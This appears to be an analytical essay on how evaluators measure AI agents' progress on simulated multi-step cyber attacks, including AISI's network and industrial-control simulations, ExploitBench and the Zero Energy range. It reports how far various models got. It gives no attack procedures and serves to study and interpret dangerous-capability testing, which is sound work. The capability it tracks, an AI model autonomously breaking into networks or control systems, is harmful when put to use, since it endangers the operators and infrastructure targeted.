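Models had been improving for well over a year before the first completions in April 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that with 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anyone who followed only completions would have missed this progress and seen a sudden jump from zero to 3 out of 10. Completions are also a noisy measure. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten attempts 35 percent of the time, so Kimi K3's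 single success is weak evidence that it can do something Opus 4.6 can't.

The average step counts also make the models look closer to a full attack than they were, since expected completions exceed actual ones in every row. A likely reason is that the steps are unequal. In the best run in the 2026 paper, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but these made up only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimated an expert would need. The remaining ten steps would therefore take an expert about three times as long each, on average, as the earlier ones. Some runs may also have run out of tokens before they failed at a step.

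An average can also combine very different runs. Kimi K3's one complete run raised its average, while its other nine runs averaged about 15.3 steps. In April, Mythos Preview's seven incomplete runs averaged about 17.7 steps. The models therefore differ by a little over two steps on incomplete runs, compared with five across all runs.

Neither number shows why a run stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix errors they caused. A tester could tell these cases apart by starting some runs at the step where others stalled.

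For some tasks, the gap between partial and full success is even wider. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and gives credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but did not reach the final stage, running its own code on the target, for any of the flaws. The most capable models reached it for 20 flaws on average. A user who wanted a finished attack would have got nothing from Kimi K3, but a government watching for danger would still have reason to care about its partial progress.

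But partial scores don't always give much warning. AISI's other early simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on an industrial control system that takes only seven steps. The most recent models in the 2026 paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The version AISI tested in April got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

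### A network with no planned route

AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in all 23 of their completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected the simulation to go unsolved for much longer.

OpenAI's models went from total failure to total success within months if judged by completions alone. But the zero doesn't show how far Sol was from succeeding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Partial progress is also harder to define on this network, because nobody can list the steps of an attack before someone has found it, which is Barak's difficulty in practice. Testers can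 still count general milestones, such as obtaining a password or taking over a first machine, but they can't be sure that those milestones are part of a successful attack.

A perfect score also hides differences. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, and completions don't distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra at all, though time and cost do. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one.

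Even a full completion of the simulation is only partial evidence about a real attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. No security staff were watching the network either, so a model that made a noticeable mistake could try something else. On a defended network, the same mistake might alert someone who would lock the intruder out and end the attack.
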